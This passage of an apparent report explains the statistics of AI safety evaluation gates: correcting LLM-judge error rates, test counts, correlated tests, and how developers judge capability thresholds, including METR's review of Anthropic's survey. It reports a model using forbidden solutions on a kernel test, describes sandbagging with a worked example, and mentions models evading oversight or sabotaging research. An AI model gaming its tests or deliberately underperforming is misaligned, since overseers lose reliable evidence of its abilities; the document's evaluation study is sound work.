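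The classifier is more lenient than Qwen3 on translation and harsher on the other two attacks, so strictness alone doesn't explain these differences. Moving the cutoff on one judge's score in *EverydayBench* left the order nearly unchanged, but changing the evaluator, as here, can reverse it. This study had no formal human labels, so it shows how much the evaluators disagree but not how accurate each one is.

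The number of tries also changes the result. With one answer per request and no jailbreak, Llama 2 had a success rate of 0% under all three evaluators. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each unchanged request and counted the request as a success if any answer succeeded, the rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. An informal reading of the answers suggested a rate of about 42%. Much of the increase therefore seems real, but a judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate, given 50 independent chances per request, would report a 39.5% success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

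### Correcting for the judge's errors

If someone has measured how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the rate it reports. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (its true-positive rate) and its specificity, which is 1 minus its false-positive rate. A positive here is a failure by the tested model. The judge's failure count mixes caught failures with false alarms, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

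Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, the judge marks 3% of responses as failures, and its specificity is 99%. If its sensitivity is 90%, the true failure rate is 0.02/0.89, or about 2.2%, and the model should pass. If its sensitivity is 30%, the true rate is 0.02/0.29, or about 6.9%, and the model should fail. The verdict changes at a sensitivity of 41%, so readers can't tell whether the model should pass from a report that gives only the judge's 3%.

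Poor specificity causes the opposite error. JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes on Mu's set of 330 answers. With that false-positive rate, a model that never failed would still be expected to show a failure rate of 3.9%. An uncorrected limit of 5% would then correspond to a true limit of about 1.3%, far stricter than the policy intended. (The false-positive rate would be lower in a test with many plain refusals.)

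A reported failure rate of zero also needs care. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge, used in production on agents that handle transactions, that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper argues that a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some cases, because the judge may miss whatever failures are occurring. Even if the judge were known to catch 20% of failures, any upper limit on the rate of flagged failures would have to be multiplied by five to give a limit on the true rate.

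Instead of correcting the rate, one can move the pass mark. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, replace a limit L on the true failure rate with

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L,

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. They then subtract a margin, because both rates are estimates. The margin keeps the chance of passing a model whose true rate is at or above the limit to a chosen level, such as 5%. The table applies their method to the example, assuming 10,000 answers graded by the judge and human labels for 200 real failures and 200 acceptable answers:

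| Judge's sensitivity | True rate if the judge reports 3% | Reported rate that matches a true 5% | Pass mark after the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 5.45% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 6.9% | 2.45% | 1.3% |

With the weaker judge, a flawless model would show about 1%, so only models with a true failure rate of about 1% or less would usually pass. The rule is still valid, but it rejects many models that meet the 5% limit. Feng and colleagues show that below a certain quality a judge isn't worth using, because a test on the human labels alone is more likely to pass a good model. In the experiments, their method had less statistical power than prediction-powered inference, which starts from the failure rate in the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to reduce the noise. They accept the lower power because their method shows how good the judge is.

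A corrected rate should come with an interval that covers uncertainty about the judge as well as the test. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the 2.2% in the example a margin of about 1.6 points either way, and the 6.9% a margin of about 4.8. The second margin is larger because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is only 0.29 for the weaker judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small.

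Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 acceptable answers, even though sensitivity made the difference between passing and failing. When failures are rare, nearly every answer is acceptable and could be wrongly flagged, so a small error in specificity has a large effect. Splitting the same number of labels into 350 for acceptable answers and 50 for failures would shrink the better judge's margin from 1.6 points to about 1.2. Lee and colleagues choose the split this way, starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind.

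The correction for the judge's errors stays valid if failures are more common in the test than in the labelled sample, but not if the judge's error rates change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies with the attack and the model. The labelled answers should therefore come from the model under test and the attacks in use, and a new judge needs a new labelled sample. The labels also have to use the same unit as the pass mark, because a judge with 99% specificity per answer has about 60% per request if each request gets 50 independent tries.

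Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because failures are rare and the missed ones are among the unflagged answers. If a model fails 2% of the time, finding 200 failures requires labelling about 10,000 randomly chosen answers. Labelling only the flagged answers is much less work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did this to correct its attack success rates, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that were right. This removes false alarms but leaves out the failures the judge missed, so for a release decision the corrected rate is a minimum.

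### How many tests a pass mark needs

Even a perfect judge scores only a sample of what a model does. If a model has a true failure rate f, the chance of no failures in N independent tests is (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on f of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), so a model with no failures in 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. Each row of this table gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but the larger tests are much more likely to pass a model whose true rate is 2%:

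| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a model with a true failure rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 10 | 336 | 92% |

Many gates compare the measured rate with the pass mark without requiring any level of confidence. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant made up of several AI agents. A new version is promoted only if it passes at least 95% of its safety tests, passes at least 80% of its tasks, and meets three other conditions. Maiorano based the pass marks on earlier internal use, and the 5% allowance on safety is for borderline cases. Over 38 runs, the test set grew from 59 to 133 tests, only some of which were about safety.

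If a gate like this ran 200 safety tests, a model with a true pass rate of 93% would reach the 95% cutoff about one time in six, and a model with a true pass rate of 96% would miss it about 18% of the time. With 59 tests, the 93% model would pass about one time in five.

An insensitive judge makes this much worse. If the judge has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%, the model with a true pass rate of 93% appears to pass about 97% of its tests, so it reaches the pass mark on 200 tests about 96% of the time. More tests would make this wrong result more likely, because the apparent rate is above the pass mark.

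Maiorano's gate also relies on checks that don't depend on a judge reading the text. When a judge graded 60 cases separately, its agreement with the gate was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Maiorano attributes the disagreements to slow responses and wrongly routed requests, which the judge couldn't detect from the text. But the judge caught poor content that the gate had missed, so a pass from either one alone would not have ruled out both kinds of fault.

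### Comparing a new version with the old one

Some gates test only whether a new version is worse than the current one. This avoids choosing an absolute pass mark but adds noise, because both versions' rates are estimates.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) simulated such gates for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The old version passed 80% to 90% of tests, depending on the category, and the worsened version's pass rate was five percentage points lower in each category. A naive gate promoted the new version unless its measured pass rate was more than three points below the old one's. With 20 to 200 tests, it promoted 29% to 42% of the worsened versions.

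200 tests aren't enough because the true drop is only two points beyond the tolerance, while the measured difference between the versions has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. Cutting wrongful promotions to 5% would take about 1,800 tests of each version. Running both versions on the same tests would reduce that number if they tend to fail the same ones, but the simulation drew their results independently.

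Zeloni and colleagues also tried a stricter gate, which estimates the probability that the new version is more than three points worse. It blocks the release if that probability is at least 80% and sends it to human review if it is between 40% and 80%:

| Tests | Worsened versions promoted, naive gate | Worsened versions promoted, stricter gate | Unchanged versions held back, stricter gate | Improved versions promoted, stricter gate |
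|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

The stricter gate does better at every size, but better statistics can't make up for too few tests. At 200 tests, the stricter gate still promotes more than a fifth of the worsened versions and holds back nearly a quarter of the unchanged ones. Its results also depend heavily on when it asks for review. With review starting at 50% instead of 40%, the same method promoted 30% to 44% of worsened versions, about as many as the naive gate.

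The simulation also assumes that each test result is correct. In a separate experiment, Zeloni and colleagues had a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, check whether answers stuck to the retrieved documents. Its AUROC was only 0.603, but it always followed the output format and gave plausible explanations, so only comparing its scores with reference labels could reveal the problem.

### Why more checks add less than they seem to

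Requiring a model to pass several tests can catch bad models that one test lets through, and it works well if the tests make their mistakes independently. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates what happens when the mistakes are correlated.

In the main example, each test passes a bad model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. There are 1,000 bad candidates for every 10 good ones, and the aim is for 99% of the models that pass every test to be good. Eight tests are enough if they are independent. A bad model passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000, while a good one passes with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

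To model dependence, Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden trait that affects all its test scores. A bad model with a high value has a flaw that hides well from the whole set of tests, so passing seven of them makes it likely to pass the eighth. The strength of this effect is the correlation between the underlying scores of models of the same kind, good or bad:

| Correlation | Tests needed | Good models that pass them all |
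|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These calculations come from a simple mathematical model, not measurements of real test suites, but they show how quickly extra tests can lose their value. Requiring a model to pass every test also has a less obvious drawback, because each added test is another chance to reject a good model. With 20 independent tests, a developer could require only 15 passes, meet the 99% target and keep almost every good candidate. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes doesn't meet the target.

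A developer who guesses the correlation can be badly wrong. Pollanen's example has 500 candidate models, 10 of them good, and 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, about 94% of the models that pass every test are good, and the expected number of false releases is 0.4. If the correlation is 0.4, only 62% are good, and the expected number of false releases rises to 4.3. A table of benchmark scores can't show which value is right, because models that differ in general quality produce correlated scores anyway. To measure the correlation, the developer needs models that people have already classified as good or bad by some other means.

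Errors on safety tests are likely to be correlated, because a judge's blind spots affect every benchmark it grades. Adding judges may not help much. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average of several judges' scores still didn't clearly track human ratings, and one judge's accuracy fell to 17% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

The same problem affects the prompts within a single test. Suppose 200 red-team prompts consist of 20 ideas with 10 rewordings each, and results for rewordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.3. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 54 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). A developer who can run 200 prompts would learn much more from 200 different ideas. A second benchmark is most useful when it uses another kind of attack and is graded by people or by a checker that doesn't read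 the text.

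## Judging a claim that a model is below a capability threshold

A pass mark on red-team attempts limits how often a model does something harmful. Developers also have to judge what a skilled user could do with the model if it had no safeguards, because that determines which safeguards it needs. The claim that a model is "below the threshold" is usually a judgement, rather than a direct measurement, of whether the model has a capability described in a policy. The scores behind that judgement come from tests that only approximate the capability.

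### From a sentence to a number

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released that February, shows the steps for one risk: AI could speed up AI research until the company's ways of assessing and limiting risk no longer work. Here they are for one of its tests:

| Step | For Opus 4.6 | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | AI research speeds up too much for safety measures to keep pace | People |
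| Capability threshold, called AI R&D-4 | The model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | People |
| Proxy test | Speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that does heavy computation | People |
| Test cutoff | 100 times faster | People, who estimate how long an expert would need |
| Score | 190 times faster at best, with the usual tools | The tested model does the work and software measures the speed |
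| Search for faulty runs | Broken grading, forbidden solutions | A Claude model, in a first trial of the method |
| Decision | Not across the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after an internal team's critique |

Software can time a program, but a person or a model has to grade a research plan or a laboratory protocol. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, human experts did the grading. If a judge model does it instead, its errors carry over into the capability claim.

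Models also affect the result in less obvious ways. The Claude-based search found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own tests, though it considers the risk small for this model.

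Most of these cutoffs can only rule a capability out. A model that can't speed up a kernel probably can't replace a researcher, but one that can speed up a kernel may still be bad at the rest of the job. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold before it is tested. Suppose also that a model that has crossed it scores above the cutoff 90% of the time, and one that hasn't does so 40% of the time. A score below the cutoff then lowers the chance to 4%, while a score above it raises the chance only to 36%.

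Now suppose models improve until those rates are 99% and 95%. Beating the cutoff then leaves the chance almost unchanged, at about 21%. Researchers call such a test saturated. The developer has lost its evidence that the model is safe, though the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### How three developers draw the line

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. The table paraphrases some of the main thresholds:

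| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | None | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
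| AI research | In February 2026, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI has already made progress much faster than in the past, or can replace any of the company's capability research teams at similar cost |

OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm would follow. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Applying a harm threshold also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would cope, and no test of the model can measure either.

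Like Anthropic, OpenAI has added safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It applied its "High" biology safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. A noisy test does less harm when developers respond to uncertainty by adding safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model gets there. An alert threshold can be based on test results, expert assessments and other information. Crossing it is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company then analyses how close the model is to that level and prepares a response, usually with extra safeguards.

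If the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. That makes sense because an alert meant to trigger early will sometimes be a false alarm. But the framework gives no values for the alert thresholds, so readers can't tell whether the company has moved one or by how much.

The April 2026 version also added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another applies when a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is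 acceptable. Google considers a model acceptable to release if it reaches neither kind of level, so if the tests fail to detect that a model has reached one, none of these extra checks happen.

Few companies attach numbers to their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On quantitative risk thresholds, eight of the twelve scored 10% or less, mostly because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10% for measurable safeguard targets, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

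These grades reflect what companies wrote rather than what they did, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies. OpenAI's threshold for the speed of AI research was one of the few that included a number, but someone still has to decide what counts as a generation of improvement.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

Anthropic's autonomy tests for Opus 4.6 did have numerical cutoffs:

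| Test | Cutoff | Opus 4.6's result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix 45 harder software bugs | More than 22.5 on average | 21.24 | No |
| Speed up a kernel | 100× | 190× at best, or 427× with experimental tools | Yes |
| Forecast a time series, medium version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 at best | Yes, in one trial |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 at best | No |
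| Get a weaker model to do well at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best | Yes |
| Speed up language-model training | 4× | 34× | Yes |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 at best, in two versions | Yes |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 98.2% of basic cases, 65.83% of complex ones | Basic cases only |
| Do research tasks like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Yes |

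The bug-fixing test belongs to an earlier checkpoint, for models that can do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 narrowly missed that cutoff but beat most of the cutoffs for replacing a researcher, which should be a harder job. The tests therefore don't form a ladder, and a model's apparent level depends heavily on which tasks the developer chose. (The miss had no practical effect, because Anthropic had already met the requirements for the checkpoint.)

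Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped rule out AI R&D-4 and that it would probably stop using them. Instead, it relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether there was more than a 50% chance that Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

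Anthropic contacted those last five people, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The final count was 0 yes answers out of 16. Anthropic had not decided in advance what count would show that the model had or lacked the capability, though it expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers across most fields.

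The company used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR accepted the company's conclusion but found the Risk Report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

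The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been 0 out of 16 whether all 16 had put the chance at 45% or at 1%. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also objects to the follow-up. Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk, so the process could lower the count but not raise it. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think anyone was strongly pressured. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

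Other objections concern the threshold itself. AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing every researcher, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not rule out such acceleration. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research.

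METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original Risk Report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. Evidence from public use could not have informed the decision to release the model. A developer also can't count on that evidence for its next model, unless the new model is only slightly more capable than the old one.

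In fairness to Anthropic, its system card called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Opus 4.6 already had the level of security that crossing AI R&D-4 would require. The company also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to meet the threshold's other main requirement. A wrong answer about the threshold would therefore have changed less than it might appear. (Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.)

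### Anthropic's move away from binary thresholds

Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 under an older policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

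Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on February 24. *Section 2* summarizes part of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to this summary, the new version puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models, and if a new model is significantly more capable, the company has to explain how that model affects the previous report.

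The policy still has capability thresholds, but it no longer lists the tests that would show a model had crossed one. Anterola and colleagues found that, for biological and chemical weapons, version 3.2 instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. The developer decides what counts as compelling in the system card, which it writes after it has the results.

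The thresholds are worded in a way that makes them hard to apply, even with good tests. CB-2, for example, covers giving significant help to expert-backed teams seeking weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic acknowledged that on a literal reading "many models already" give such help. Anthropic argued that this reading missed the risks the policy was about, and said it expected to revise the text.

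By September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 described CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which it called the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Helping an expert is much easier than replacing one, so a model could meet the April wording and fall short of this one. The two verdicts of "below CB-2" therefore don't mean quite the same thing, though the new description may well be closer to the real danger. Anthropic held the September judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5.

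For AI research, the claims in recent cards rest largely on comparisons. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rates the model as equal to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability and judges that it isn't close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. In the September card, Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as much less capable than those employees. These comparisons draw on much more of what the company knows than a kernel test does.

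A comparison with an earlier model is only as reliable as the judgement about that model, and many small gains in capability can add up to crossing a threshold without anyone noticing. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in the Opus 4.6 card when discussing scores on a creative biology test. The scores were most useful for comparing models, and Anthropic gave the effect as a reason not to treat them as strong evidence that a model was below the next threshold.

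### Similar hacking ability under two policies

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks that test narrower skills.

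Under OpenAI's policy, GPT-5.5 counted as "High" for cybersecurity, which called for extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy required nothing specific for Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had described a possible cyber threshold but left its exact definition for later, and version 3.0 dropped it. Anterola and colleagues use the two releases to show how similar evidence can trigger a formal response at one company and not at another.

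They compare Mythos Preview's 6 completed runs out of 10 with GPT-5.5's 2 out of 10, but those figures come from different rounds of testing. The 6 comes from the later round, which tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 in that round. With only ten runs each, chance could easily explain either gap.

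The companies' actions also differed less than their policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows that the company had already applied its High cyber safeguards to another general-purpose model in March, before any model had completed AISI's attack, so the GPT-5.5 result did not prompt OpenAI to apply them for the first time. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to named partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its strongest safeguards to date. Anthropic's response was arguably more cautious, but an outsider couldn't have predicted it from the company's policy, because a general release would not have crossed any of the policy's cyber thresholds.

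Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero, given a fixed set-up and a budget of 100 million tokens. They prefer this to a cutoff such as 5% because someone would have to defend the choice of 5%, whereas going from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it is a real change.

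To keep the result from depending on one lucky run, the rule also requires the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But the lower end is above zero exactly when there is at least one completion, so a single completion still triggers the rule. With one completion in ten runs, for example, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%.

The number of runs therefore matters a lot. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, but less than a 1% chance of failing all hundred. Anterola and colleagues require developers to fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, a developer who wanted to stay under the threshold could do fewer runs.

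### When a low score hides an ability

A test measures what a model achieved with particular tools, instructions and computing budget. If better ones would have produced a higher score, the test has under-elicited the model's ability. In the kernel test, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) raised Opus 4.6's best speedup from 190-fold to 427-fold. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. If the cutoff had been 300-fold, the model would have scored below it with the first scaffold and far above it with the second.

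Computing budgets have the same effect. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On the network attack, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. If a cutoff doesn't specify a computing budget, a model can more easily stay below it when the tester uses less computing.

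Under-elicitation can only make a model look weaker than it is, so a low score is less informative than a high one. High scores can mislead for other reasons, such as the forbidden solutions in the kernel test. Anthropic tries to compensate for under-elicitation by testing several versions of each model, some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and using the highest score. This is sensible, but it can't measure how much a scaffold that nobody has built yet would improve the model's performance.

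How much margin to allow depends on whether others might try harder than the developer to draw out the capability. Google's framework points out that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company puts into testing for it, so tests for misuse need to be conservative. But it assumes that nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with Google's models, so the company can also use its own rate of progress as evidence.

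A model might also deliberately fail tasks it could complete if it recognises a test and has some reason to appear weak. Researchers call this sandbagging. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of tasks and the cutoff is 50%. If it deliberately fails three in ten of the tasks it can solve, it scores 49%, but anyone who elicits its full performance could still use it to solve 70% of the set.

If a model scores too low because it recognises the test, running more tasks won't correct the score, and better scaffolds may not help either. One method from Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 addresses the cause by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and then running the tests again. A higher score would suggest that the ordinary result was too low, but an unchanged score could also mean that the method failed to suppress the right representations.

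### Fixed lines or overall judgement

The case for a fixed line is that a developer chooses it before knowing which result would be convenient. Once a model is ready, delaying it costs money and disappoints customers, so developers can find reasons to believe an awkward result doesn't count. Outsiders can also check a fixed line. Anterola and colleagues add that when companies' thresholds aren't comparable, a company with weaker thresholds can claim to be as safe as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to relax theirs.

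Supporters of overall judgement can cite the Opus 4.6 tests in reply. The model beat most of the cutoffs, yet both Anthropic and METR concluded that it could not fully automate AI research. A company bound by those cutoffs would have had to declare that the model had crossed the threshold, when it almost certainly hadn't. Repeated false alarms would give the company a reason to choose tests on which its models would stay below the cutoffs, or to adjust the models until they did.

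But a false alarm about Opus 4.6 would have done little harm, since Anthropic prepared the sabotage report anyway. The objection is much stronger if crossing the threshold means halting a release.

The best argument for overall judgement is that it can use evidence nobody thought to put in a test. METR, for example, drew on months of public use to reach a conclusion that the survey couldn't support. Judgement can also catch dangers that the thresholds leave out, as when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview despite having no cyber threshold.

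Advocates of fixed cutoffs would answer that the same freedom lets a developer discount evidence it doesn't like. Anthropic's survey began with five worrying answers out of 16 and ended with none. The five people may have misunderstood the question, but no rule written beforehand determined whether their first or revised answers should count.

Outside review is the obvious remedy, and METR's report shows that it can find real faults. Since version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, so the option did little to constrain the developer's judgement in that case.

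Developers can loosen even a fixed numeric cutoff. In earlier rounds of a virology trial, Anthropic had said that it would be an important signal if experts using its model made fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 on average. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the figure to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. The group that used the model averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both cutoffs, so the change didn't affect the result, but it made the cutoff harder for a later model to meet. Because Anthropic published both figures and its reason, readers can judge the change for themselves, which they couldn't do if the standard had been unstated.

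California's SB-53 may discourage companies from setting precise thresholds. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The law doesn't set a shared capability threshold for all developers, so a company that promises to act when a score passes 0.6 gives regulators a definite commitment to enforce, unlike one that promises to act on "meaningful uplift".

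Much of the benefit of a fixed cutoff comes from committing to it in advance, and a developer can do that with any kind of evidence. Before sending out the survey, Anthropic could have stated how many answers of "likely" would count as a warning, whether people could change their answers afterwards, and how it would handle any changes. It would still have relied on judgement, but METR could have checked whether the company followed its own rules.

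## Replacing a single line with bands, abstention and review

A gate doesn't have to turn its score into a plain yes or no. The alternatives keep the score but do more with it, and each has its own costs:

| Alternative | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Middle band | A stronger model or a person decides the uncertain cases | Money, delay and the reviewer's own mistakes |
| Abstention | The gate gives no verdict when it is unsure | Someone has to deal with what is left over |
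| Graded responses | A limited answer between full help and refusal | Some help for attackers, and worse answers for more harmless users |
| Scores added up over a session or account | Patterns that no single request shows | Later detection and more stored data about users |
| Random audits of items that passed | An estimate of what the gate misses | Many checks for each miss found |

### A review band on the running gate

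Suppose the gate in the running example passes requests that score below 1.826, blocks those above 2.826, and holds the rest for review. About 31,600 of every million requests fall in this band, and 31 of them are harmful. If the reviewers are always right, the system stops 88 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 75 under a single cutoff, and blocks about 2,360 harmless ones instead of 9,999. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 1,050 hours.

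In the upper half of the band, above the old cutoff of 2.326, reviewers read about 7,660 requests and release 7,640 harmless ones that the old gate would have blocked. In the lower half, they read about 23,900 requests to find 13 more harmful ones, or one for every 1,840 reviews. A team that mainly wants fewer false alarms could skip reviewing the lower half.

If the reviewers can handle only 10,000 requests, the result depends on what happens to the others:

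| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked per million |
|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 2.326, no review | 75 | 9,999 |
| Whole band reviewed | 88 | 2,360 |
| 10,000 reviewed at random, the rest pass | 67 | 2,360 |
| 10,000 reviewed at random, the rest blocked | 88 | 23,900 |
| 10,000 reviewed at random, the old cutoff decides the rest | 79 | 7,580 |
| 10,000 highest scores reviewed, the rest pass | 78 | 2,360 |

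In the third row, the band lets more harm through than the single cutoff it replaced. This could easily happen by accident if software releases held requests after a time limit, and an attacker could cause it by flooding the queue. The team therefore needs a rule for what happens when the queue is full. The options in the last two rows do better than the single cutoff.

Reviewers also make mistakes and have cutoffs of their own. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), no cutoff on the auditors' stated suspicion gave both high detection and few false alarms. If reviewers in the running example stop 80% of the harmful requests they see and 5% of the harmless ones, the full band stops 82 harmful requests and blocks about 3,900 harmless ones.

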